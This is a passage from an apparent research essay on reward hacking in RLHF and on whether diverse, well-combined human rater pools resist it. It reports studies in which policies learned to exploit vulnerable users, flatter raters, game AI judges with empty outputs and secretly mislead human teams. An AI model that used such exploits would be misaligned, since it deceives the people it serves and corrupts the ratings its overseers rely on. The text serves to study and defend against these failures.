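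Clues of that quality would be much less useful in a pool where only 2% of users are vulnerable. Only about 7% of the users this chatbot treated as vulnerable would actually be vulnerable, so the exploit would have to gain 13 times as much from each of them as it lost with each of the others. The researchers expected the rates to change with the share of vulnerable users. A policy trained where vulnerable users are this rare might wait for clearer signs before acting, so this calculation does not prove that the pool would be safe.

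The clues also don't need to have anything to do with gullibility. In another experiment, vulnerable users' profiles differed from other users' only in suggesting that they liked red instead of blue. The chatbot learned to exploit them faster than when the profile described them as gullible, perhaps because it was initially more careful with people described that way. A developer therefore can't make raters anonymous just by removing the characteristics that seem relevant. A model could use a spelling habit or a favourite subject just as well if it happened to correlate with susceptibility.

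These results come from simulated users who fell into two distinct types, and real people are probably harder to tell apart. But the chatbot only had to learn which users would reward a single crude tactic, which is easier than tailoring a political argument to each person.

### Anonymous annotators and people who write their own prompts

Many paid annotators rate answers to prompts that someone else wrote. If the developer assigns those answers to raters at random, the policy cannot infer from the prompt who will rate its answer. Resistant raters then still provide protection, as Williams and colleagues argued.

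Raters who write their own prompts reveal much more about themselves. Their questions can show their profession, education, first language and opinions, and a longer conversation also shows how they react to praise or disagreement. In the harder version of the therapy experiment, where vulnerable and other users sounded much alike, the chatbot struggled to distinguish them after one message but did so easily in two-turn conversations. Limiting how many weeks a rater spends with a model would not prevent recognition that fast.

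This problem is worse when a few raters supply most of the data. The roughly 20 crowdworkers who did most of Anthropic's early rating each supplied about 4% of the data on average, twice the share of vulnerable users in the therapy experiment. A policy that could recognize one of these workers by their writing would have had enough examples to learn what they liked. Nothing suggests that this happened at Anthropic, but the size of the pool alone would not have prevented it.

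A developer can restore much of the rater's anonymity by asking someone other than the prompt's writer to rate the conversation. The clues in the prompt then describe the writer and no longer predict how the rater will react. But a stranger may not know what the writer wanted or whether the advice fitted their circumstances, so this works better for factual questions than for personal ones.

Product feedback is the hardest case, because the person who rates the reply is usually the person it was written for. Stored memories can give the model information about that person before the conversation starts. After the GPT-4o update, these memories sometimes made the model's flattery worse, but that doesn't show that training had taught it to pick out susceptible people. A developer could exclude conversations that used stored memories from the training data, but the rest would still contain whatever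 users revealed in their messages.

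## How should the ratings of a diverse pool be combined?

Raters who recognize an exploit protect a model only if their low marks affect the final reward. OpenAI's expert testers felt that GPT-4o seemed off, but the company gave more weight to users' approval. Similarly, a minority's warning can be lost when ratings are combined. Stricter formulas give that minority more influence, but they also lead to more good outputs being rejected, and they count a low mark the same whether the rater found a mistake or disliked the style.

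### Five votes on one output

Suppose five raters judge each output independently, and the developer accepts it if at least m of them approve. If each rater approves a wrong output with probability p, the chance that the output gets through is

P(at least m approvals) = sum from k = m to 5 of C(5, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(5 − k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of five. For p, we can use the false positive rates of Wen and colleagues' readers, which rose from 46.7% to 70.2% when a policy trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Suppose also that each rater approves 80% of correct outputs.

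| Approvals required | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training | Correct outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 47% | 70% | 80% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 44% | 84% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 15% | 53% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 2% | 17% | 33% |

Before training, a majority vote of five raters rejects slightly more wrong outputs than a single rater does, but after training it rejects fewer, even though the developer is paying four extra raters. Requiring unanimous approval still rejects most wrong outputs after training, but it also rejects two thirds of the correct ones.

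If the policy earns one point for each accepted output, its incentive to be correct is the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs. After training, that difference is about 0.10 with either a single rater or a majority, 0.16 with unanimity and 0.20 when four of the five must approve. Four out of five was also the best rule before training, but in other cases the best threshold may change during training, because it depends on the raters' error rates, which change as the policy learns.

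A larger pool allows a more precise threshold. Even after training, requiring 76 approvals from 100 independent raters would accept about 87% of correct outputs and 12% of wrong ones, whereas a simple majority would accept nearly everything.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two premises. Every voter must have the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters must be right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises toward 1 as the number of voters grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, that probability falls toward 0 instead.

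Raters can seem to meet the first premise because their average accuracy is above 50%, even when they fail it on wrong outputs. After training, the raters in the example judge 80% of correct outputs correctly but only about 30% of wrong ones. If half of all outputs are correct, each rater is right about 55% of the time. But the majority vote of a very large pool of these raters would approve every output and be right only 50% of the time.

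Secret ballots don't make votes independent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists influences that voters share even if they never communicate, such as evidence, concepts, methods, or a hot and noisy room. These are sources of the shared error discussed in earlier sections.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem that allows for misleading cases, in which most voters are wrong, as long as voters face equally clear cases at least as often. Larger groups still do better than small ones, but even an enormous group remains fallible because it gets the misleading cases wrong.

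Training a policy against raters threatens this weaker assumption too, because it favours misleading outputs. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time about clear outputs and 20% of the time about misleading ones. If 10% of outputs are misleading, a single rater is right 74% of the time and the majority vote of a very large pool is right 90% of the time. If training raises that share to 60%, the single rater is right 44% of the time and the majority vote 40%.

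The effect of overlapping errors depends on the voting rule. If half of the wrong outputs fool every rater, and each of the rest fools each rater independently with a probability of 40.4%, each rater's false positive rate is still 70.2%. A majority of five then accepts 66% of wrong outputs, compared with 84% if all errors were independent, so overlap makes majority voting less harmful in this case. But unanimity accepts 51% instead of 17%. A developer who assumes independent votes will therefore greatly overestimate the protection a strict rule gives.

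### From votes to marks

The same choice arises when raters give marks. A majority vote corresponds to using the median mark, and unanimity corresponds to using the lowest. A developer can also choose a mark in between, such as the 20th percentile, which for 20 raters is roughly the fourth-lowest mark.

Suppose that 20 raters mark each answer and that 70% of people fall for a fake citation, as Ana does. An answer with a fake citation then averages 7.2, which beats an ordinary answer's 6. Under the minimum rule it almost always gets a 3, because at least one of the 20 raters marks like Ben. But if each rater carelessly gives a very low mark to 5% of good answers, 64% of good answers will receive at least one such mark. Using the fourth-lowest mark instead gives a very low score to only 1.6% of good answers and still catches the fake citation 89% of the time.

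Using a low percentile of the ratings therefore offers much of the protection of using the minimum, without letting one careless rater veto an answer. It requires many ratings of each output, because with five raters the 20th percentile is roughly the lowest rating.

A penalty on disagreement uses all the marks. If a share s of the pool falls for the citation, the variance of its marks is 36 × s × (1 − s). With the penalty weight of 0.5 from the earlier example with reward models, its final mark is

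3 + 6s − 18 × s × (1 − s)

The citation now beats an ordinary answer only if it fools more than 86% of the pool, compared with 50% when the developer averages the ratings.

The penalty discourages exploits that work on only some raters, but it also increases the reward for improving them until they work on nearly everyone. Raters disagree most when a trick fools half of them, so the penalty shrinks as the trick fools more than half. If a policy improves its fake citations until they fool 90% of raters instead of 50%, their average mark rises from 6 to 8.4, while their penalized mark rises from 1.5 to about 6.8.

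### An experiment with simulated annotators

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested a related rule on a simulated agent moving around a small grid. The agent could reach a goal worth 10 points or collect 4 points from a trap that was really harmful. Three simulated annotators rated its moves, and the agent kept five separate estimates of each move's value. It then chose moves by

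score = average value / (1 + λ × (α × model disagreement + β × annotator disagreement))

Both kinds of disagreement are measured as standard deviations. λ sets the overall strength of the discount, and α and β divide it between the two kinds. With λ at 2 and both α and β at 0.5, a move worth 8 points drops to 2 if the annotators' ratings have a standard deviation of 3 and the five estimates agree. An undisputed move worth 5 points keeps its full value and ranks higher.

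| How the agent used disagreement | Average visits to the trap |
|---|---|
| Did not measure it | 16.2 |
| Measured both kinds but did not discount | 13.5 |
| Discounted for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounted for model disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounted for both | about 0 |

Measuring the disagreement helped very little unless the agent acted on it. Similarly, a developer has to choose a rule that uses the differences within a pool.

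The result is weak evidence about real raters, because Singha designed the annotators to disagree about the trap. One rated it close to its true value, another found it moderately attractive, and the third rated it erratically. If all three had found it equally attractive, their disagreement would have been zero, and only the disagreement between the agent's own estimates could have lowered the trap's score. Avoiding the trap also didn't make the agent good at its task, since its average true score rose from −19.8 but was still negative, at −4.0.

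### When raters disagree about taste

The main objection to strict rules is that raters often disagree for reasons unrelated to exploits. Two people may want different amounts of detail, or disagree about what a chatbot should refuse to do. If a developer penalizes every such disagreement, the policy will learn to produce bland answers that nobody objects to.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined how often this happens in two collections of comparisons where several people had judged each pair of answers. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had a strong preference, they found that people preferred different answers in 39% of about 10,000 pairs in one collection, MultiPref, and 24% of about 12,000 in the other, HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair:

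| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes or invented content | 14% | 24% |

Factors such as style and unclear requests contributed to over 75% of disagreements. A penalty on disagreement would therefore mostly penalize differences in taste, at least for ordinary answers like these.

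The figures may understate how useful disagreement is as a warning. If a long answer impresses one rater and annoys another, their tastes may differ, but the first may also have mistaken padding for substance. The researchers' own labels matched only moderately well (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The figures also leave out any mistake that fooled every annotator, since it would have produced no disagreement.

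Disagreement about safety can reflect differences in values. Homan, Taylor and their co-authors collected 40 ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations, and about a quarter of the conversations split the raters nearly evenly between safe and unsafe. A small panel could miss such a split. If 20 of 40 raters call a conversation safe and the other 20 call it unsafe, three of them chosen at random will all agree 23% of the time.

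Some disagreement is just inconsistency. Nineteen of the raters took part again four months later, and one of them changed an earlier answer 3,199 times. The researchers say that distinguishing good disagreement from bad needs more work.

### Asking separate questions

A developer can separate questions of fact from questions of preference. Raters might first answer whether each cited page exists and supports the claim, and then say which answer they prefer. The developer could apply a strict rule to the factual questions and average the preferences. If Ben discovered that a cited page doesn't exist, that would disqualify the answer, however much the other raters liked it. His dislike of long answers would only be averaged with the other raters' preferences.

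Voting theory supports this division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that jury theorems apply only where there is a correct answer independent of the vote, and that judgments of taste may not have one. For example, a group of raters can be wrong about whether a source exists, but it is much less clear that they can be wrong about whether a poem is pleasant.

Asking separate questions won't produce separate judgments if a rater's view on one question influences their answer to the other. The crowdworkers who marked errors in assertive answers were answering a question about facts, but the tone still affected them. Many safety questions also combine facts and values, because raters may disagree both about how likely some advice is to cause harm and about how much risk is acceptable. A developer might still give a minority a veto over such questions. Zhang and colleagues mention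 a policy of refusing a request if any user thinks the model should refuse. Choosing such a policy means deciding whose values to protect, which the developer can't leave to a formula.

Another option is to investigate disagreements instead of lowering the answer's mark. In both of Zhang and colleagues' collections, if the samples are typical, roughly 55 of every 1,000 pairs are disputed at least partly because of a mistake. To find them, a reviewer would have to check all the disputed pairs, about 390 of every 1,000 in MultiPref or 240 in HelpSteer2, which is four to seven pairs for each one that involves a mistake. This is a lot of work, but less than checking every pair, and it doesn't penalize an answer for being unusual.

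A reward model could also learn to predict disagreement, so that the developer wouldn't need several ratings of every output. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict the spread of people's ratings as well as the average. Given one pair of outputs that people strongly disputed and one that they agreed about, the best of these models identified the disputed pair about 62% of the time in MultiPref and 65% in HelpSteer2, while ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing. The improvement is modest, and a prediction learned from past disagreements may fail on a new kind of exploit.

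Ignoring disagreement also has a drawback. The ordinary reward models rated one answer above the other about as decisively when people disagreed as when they agreed. A policy trained on them would learn the majority's taste as if everyone shared it, along with any exploit that works on the majority.

### Does discussion work better than voting?

Votes and marks record raters' conclusions but not their reasons. If Ben can tell the other raters that a cited page doesn't exist, they can check it and change their marks, and even a majority vote will then reject the answer.

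Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago tested the value of discussion in *Group discussion improves lie detection* (2015). In four experiments, groups were consistently better than individuals at telling truths from lies, according to Medical Xpress' *New study finds group discussion improves lie detection* (2015). Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village* describes experiments in which groups of three always did better than individuals at judging whether people in videos were lying. The article distinguishes pooling people's separate estimates, as a vote does, from sharing the information behind those estimates, which earlier research suggests may lead to better judgments.

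Voting alone would probably add little on such a task because, as Medical Xpress notes, people usually detect lies only slightly better than chance. If three independent judges are each right 54% of the time, their majority is right only 56% of the time.

Results from other experiments are less consistent. Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues note in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals* that Klein and Epley's groups were better than individuals at recognizing lies but not truths, and that the groups were not simply more suspicious. The paper also cites two studies in which groups did no better than individuals, although one of these used only two speakers.

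In one experiment, 250 people judged written accounts of holidays, half of them invented. Most participants then read the verdicts and reasons of between one and 13 other people before deciding again. Accuracy across all participants, including a control group that saw only summaries of the accounts, rose from 64.6% to 66.6%. The number of other opinions made no significant difference, and part of the improvement may have come from answering a second time. Reading other people's reasons may help less than being able to question them.

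Discussion may also make people too sure of themselves. Frank, Paolantonio and colleagues (2004) had students judge whether videotaped opinions were truthful, either alone or in groups of six. The groups were more accurate than individuals about lies but not about truths, and their members were more confident in their abilities afterward.

Discussion can sometimes correct a mistake that everyone in the group has made, which counting votes cannot do. In *Thinking together*, Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026) had 111 students rate two true and two false news stories, then reconsider some alone and discuss others for six minutes in groups of three. On a six-point scale, accuracy on false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion and from 3.88 to 4.08 after individual reflection, an increase that could be due to chance.

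In four of the groups, all three members initially believed the false story. After discussing it, 5 of these 12 decided it was false. A vote before the discussion would have been unanimous and wrong, with no disagreement to warn the developer. Twelve people are too few to show how often this happens, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Ratings of true stories also became slightly less accurate, though not significantly, so some students may simply have become more sceptical.

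Students moved towards better judgments more readily than towards worse ones. Of the 45 students whose partners were initially more accurate, 30 improved, while 16 of the 44 whose partners were initially less accurate got worse. This suggests that students were influenced partly by good arguments and weren't only deferring to their partners.

The result could be different if the most confident rater dominates. Koriat (2015) explains that confidence tends to follow what most people believe, whether or not it is true. On questions that most people get wrong, the people who answer wrongly are more confident. When researchers put people into artificial pairs and always took the more confident member's answer, the pairs did worse on such questions than their less accurate members did alone. An exploit that fools most raters creates this kind of question.

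An AI that takes part in the discussion can do further damage. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had 25 teams of three students answer trivia questions with an AI assistant. After ten rounds, the assistant began trying to mislead the teams without their being told. Average scores fell with both versions of the assistant, but only one drop was statistically significant. The teams learned to distrust the assistant, but they didn't learn which teammates to trust, even though they saw the correct answer after every round. Raters seldom get such feedback, so they would probably find it even harder to tell which of them are reliable.

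Klein and Epley's groups discussed the speakers among themselves, whereas these students let the source of the misleading answers join the team. A developer who wants raters to confer should therefore keep the model they are rating out of the conversation. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because raters will still see the model's output, including any persuasive arguments.

Raters should record their judgments before they discuss them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deliberation gives each person a wider range of information but reduces the differences within the group. Three matching votes cast after a discussion may therefore provide little more information than one, and a developer who kept only those votes would have no record of the raters' original disagreement.

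Six minutes of discussion among three people takes 18 minutes of paid time per output, so few developers could afford it for every output. The obvious ones to discuss are those that divide the raters on a factual question. Discussion should also cover a few outputs that every rater approved, since the students who changed their minds in unanimous groups had given no earlier sign that anything was wrong.

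## How can a developer test whether a rater pool protects?

A developer can recruit a varied pool, rotate it and combine its ratings carefully, and still not know whether its members make different mistakes on the outputs that training produces. To find out, the developer has to train a policy on some people's ratings, then test whether its outputs also fool other people. This test requires a way to establish the truth without relying on ratings, because raters who all make the same mistake look just like raters who are all right.

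### What demographics and agreement rates leave out

Demographic variety is easy to measure but predicts little about how people rate. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed two datasets with about 31,000 judgments of hate speech and offensive language. Once they accounted for differences between individual annotators and between texts, no annotator characteristic, such as gender or education, had a clear effect of its own. Some characteristics did matter for particular kinds of text. In one dataset, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more. A developer would therefore need to know which characteristic matters for which exploit, which these datasets can't show because they contain no exploits.

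Agreement rates are no more informative, because raters can agree on a mistake. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated data for three language models scoring 120 short texts. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.88 with the average of three human raters, and each model was highly consistent when it repeated its ratings. But Kishore had deliberately made the models overrate longer texts, and none of the usual measures of consistency or agreement revealed it. The bias appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between the models' scores and the human scores grew with length. Kishore could use the human scores as an outside standard, but a developer who is testing human raters needs a different one.

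Agreement can also change during training. Eisenstein and colleagues repeatedly sampled summaries from a policy as it trained and had pairs of reward models rank them. The pairs agreed less as training went on, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was small. Human raters might instead agree more, as Broomell and Budescu's model suggests. Either way, the developer has to measure the raters' errors on optimized outputs.

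### Splitting the people as well as the data

Bai and colleagues ran an early version of such a test. They trained two reward models on separate halves of the data, and the models' scores eventually diverged. Larger reward models held up better than smaller ones. The researchers called these experiments inconclusive because both reward models might fail in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the two models had the same pretraining, so the gap between their scores may understate the exploitation.

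The experiment also divided comparisons, not people. A few crowdworkers had supplied most of the data, so a random split would have put them in both halves. Ouyang and colleagues did separate the labelers for InstructGPT, but tested the reward models only on ordinary answers. A test of a rater pool needs to combine the two approaches:

1. Divide the raters at random into a training group and a held-out group. If possible, add a second held-out group of people who were recruited elsewhere or who check claims in a different way.
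2. Train a reward model on the training group's ratings alone, optimize a policy against it, and save copies of the policy at several stages.
3. Have all the groups judge the same outputs, some from before training and some from each saved copy, without telling them which are which.
4. Establish which outputs are actually correct, for example by running the programs or opening the cited pages.
5. Compare how much each group's false positive rate rose.

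The share of the rise that carries over to the held-out group is T, the measure of transfer from the experiments on new people. These invented results show three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Training group's false positive rate | Held-out group's false positive rate | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits depend on the training group | 45% → 65% | 45% → 47% | 0.1 |
| Exploits transfer | 45% → 65% | 45% → 63% | 0.9 |
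| Training finds few exploits | 45% → 46% | 45% → 46% | Too small a rise to calculate |

In the first case, adding the held-out raters to the pool would probably help, since they reject most of the outputs that newly fool the training group. In the second, more raters of the same kind would add little. The developer should check whether the outputs also fool the second held-out group and, if they don't, recruit more people like those raters. In the third, the pool has protected so far, although more training could still expose a weakness.

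The pool may have prevented some exploits even if T is high, because the exploits that survive a large pool are the ones that transfer best. To check, the developer can train a second policy on a narrower pool, with the same number of ratings and amount of optimization. If the policy trained on the varied pool gives more correct answers, the variety helped.

This comparison has to use verified quality, because ratings can improve while the work doesn't. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an AI system that was supposed to find defects and explain its reasoning. A change to its instructions made it adopt the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The share of its explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

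### Are different raters fooled by the same outputs?

Group averages can't show whether the same outputs fool everyone. If every rater judges every output, the developer can find out by splitting each error into parts, a method that Kishore's tutorial applies to ratings under the name generalizability theory. An error here is a rater's mark minus the output's verified quality:

error = overall average + output effect + rater effect + interaction

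The output effect measures how much more the raters overrate this output than the others. The rater effect measures how generous this rater is in general. The interaction is what remains, such as one rater's particular fondness for one output.

Here are invented errors for two pools of three raters. Each cell lists the errors of raters 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| | Pool A: errors | Pool A: average | Pool B: errors | Pool B: average |
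|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 6, 1, 2 | 3 | 6, 5, 4 | 5 |
| Output 2 | 4, 5, 0 | 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 |
| Output 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Each rater's average | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 |

The overall average is 3 in both pools. Rater 2 in pool A overrates output 1 by only 1 point. That rater's average is 3 and so is the output's, so both effects are zero and the interaction is 1 − 3 = −2. Squaring each effect and adding the squares over all nine marks gives:

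| Source of variation | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 24 |
| Rater | 6 | 6 |
| Interaction | 24 | 0 |

Pool A helps because its raters overrate different outputs, so after averaging, the policy gains nothing by favoring any of the three. Pool B doesn't help because its raters all overrate output 1 the most. A policy would learn to produce outputs like it, and adding more raters like these would not change that. Each rater makes the same three errors in both pools, but on different outputs, so testing the raters one at a time could not tell the pools apart.

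Both pools also overrate the three outputs by an average of 3 points. If the raters judge ordinary outputs correctly, those 3 points are a shared error too, but they appear in the overall average instead of the output effect. The sample should therefore include outputs from before training.

With real data, random noise makes some outputs look more overrated than others even when the raters share no error. For I outputs and J raters, the developer can correct for this by dividing the output sum by I − 1 and the interaction sum by (I − 1)(J − 1), then calculating

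shared error variance = (output result − interaction result) / J

This gives (12 − 0)/3 = 4 for pool B. For pool A it gives (0 − 6)/3 = −2, which the developer would report as zero because a variance can't be negative. The effective number of raters is therefore one for pool B and three for pool A. A real test needs far more than three outputs, and enough raters to represent the people the developer might hire.

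If each rater judges each output only once, the interaction also includes momentary carelessness. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own analysis. Averaging reduces both kinds of error, but a developer can use only the stable differences between raters to decide whom to recruit. Having raters judge some outputs again a few weeks later would help separate those differences from carelessness.

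### Why the test needs an outside check

Without verified quality, the developer would have to split the raw marks, and the output effect would mix real quality with error the raters share. In Kishore's example, the models' scores seemed to contain more information about the texts than the human scores, but part of that apparent information was the bias towards length.

Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone can't reveal a shared error, at least without further assumptions, rests on a simple identity. In the notation used earlier, rater j's mark is the true quality q plus a shared error c and a rater-specific error u_j. For any number h,

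q + c + u_j = (q + h) + (c − h) + u_j

The scores and the disagreement between raters are the same whether the true quality is q or q + h. The proof concerns AI judges but uses only their scores, so it also applies to people. A held-out group can't solve the problem if its members make the same error.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate several tests for a disease without a definitive way to diagnose it. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, the statisticians Dodd and Albert found that estimates of the tests' accuracy depended on what researchers assumed about how the tests' errors overlap, and that researchers could hardly ever tell from the data which assumption was right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that identifying the right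 assumption is typically very difficult with ten or fewer tests.

When even a small percentage of patients had a definitive diagnosis, the estimates hardly depended on the assumption. This is encouraging for developers, who can rarely verify every output. But a small random sample may miss a rare exploit. If 1% of outputs contain a fake citation, a reviewer has to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Once optimization raises that share to 63%, as it did when Ana chose among 100 answers, checking five outputs gives a 99% chance. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on highly rated outputs from late in training, including those that every rater approved.

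### When the outside check makes mistakes too

For many tasks, the best available check on a rater pool is fallible, such as a specialist's opinion. Suppose an output's true quality is q, the pool's average mark is q + z, and the specialist's mark is q + η₁, where z and η₁ are errors. The gap between the two marks is z − η₁. If the errors are unrelated and average zero, the average squared gap is the variance of z plus the variance of η₁, so the specialist's errors make the pool look worse than it is.

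Afrin and Shihab's solution is to use two checks, which they call anchors. With a second anchor whose error is η₂, the developer multiplies the two gaps instead of squaring one:

average of (z − η₁) × (z − η₂) = variance of z

The anchors' errors drop out if they average zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with the raters' errors. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, one noisy anchor gave an estimate of 1.626, while two equally noisy anchors gave 0.623.

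The method can fail badly when the errors are related. If the same trick fools both anchors and the raters to the same degree, then η₁, η₂ and z are equal, both gaps are zero, and the pool appears to make no errors. If the anchors share a mistake that the raters don't make, the pool appears worse than it is. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that medical tests often have related errors because they work in similar ways, for example by measuring the same biomarker.

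Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work differently from each other, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge. When they compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors, the models' scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts. They have confirmed only in simulations that the two-anchor method works.

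The two-anchor method is also the basis of their guarantee about how far selection could inflate the winner's score, which needs far more data than they had. The calculation uses pairs of answers to the same question, which removes any error that affects all answers to that question equally. With m pairs and scores between 0 and 1, the estimated variance needs a safety margin of

4 × √(log(1/0.025) / 2m)

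With 80 pairs, the margin was 0.61, about 36 times the typical estimate of 0.017. Reducing the margin to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs. That may be feasible when a computer can check the answers, but a specialist who spent five minutes on each answer would need almost 17,000 hours.

Developers can detect a large problem with much less data. A test with about 95 independent judgments of wrong outputs from before training and 95 from after would detect a rise in the false positive rate from 45% to 65% 80% of the time. Telling whether the held-out group's rate rose much less than the training group's, as in the first row of the earlier table, would take about 235 judgments per group at each stage. A test of this size could show that a pool is failing, but it can't guarantee that a pool will keep protecting against a policy that continues to search for ways to exploit raters.

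### Predicting which weaknesses training will find

A developer can also look for likely exploits before training starts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with AI judges deciding whether its answers were correct. Some of the judges often accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers studied 14 such patterns and calculated an exposure for each:

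exposure = responses per training step × share of responses showing the pattern × judge's false positive rate for it

This is how many times per step the policy would initially receive a reward for the pattern. The policy rarely produced any of the patterns by itself, so the researchers first trained it on examples that included them at different rates.

The policy learned an exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only 6. In six further runs, the researchers chose two patterns so that exposure predicted the policy would exploit one first, while either the false positive rate or the policy's own habits predicted the other. In all six, the policy first exploited the pattern that exposure predicted. Exposure was less reliable for predicting later exploits, since in three of these runs the policy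 later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where the policy earned few rewards for honest work. This training method compares each answer with other answers to the same problem, so it reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts that pattern more often than the policy's typical answer. The researchers' refined score therefore uses the difference between those two acceptance rates, and it separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did.

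A developer could make the same calculation for a human pool, using the share of raters that each exploit fools. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain a fake citation, which fools 70% of raters, and 10% make a wrong answer sound confident, which fools 30%. On hard questions, where raters approve 20% of typical answers, the scores are proportional to 0.01 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.005 for fake citations and 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.01 for confident wrong answers. The policy would probably learn to sound confident first, even though fake citations fool more people. On easy questions, where raters approve 65% of typical answers, the policy would gain nothing by making wrong answers sound confident. A pool that seems safe on easy questions may therefore be vulnerable on hard ones, so the test should include both.

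Lyu and colleagues studied one small model, AI judges and already known patterns. Human raters would probably reject a lone brace, and the exploits that do fool them may not be on anyone's list. The calculation can help a developer decide which known weaknesses to fix first, but to find new ones, the developer still has to train a policy and check what it produces.
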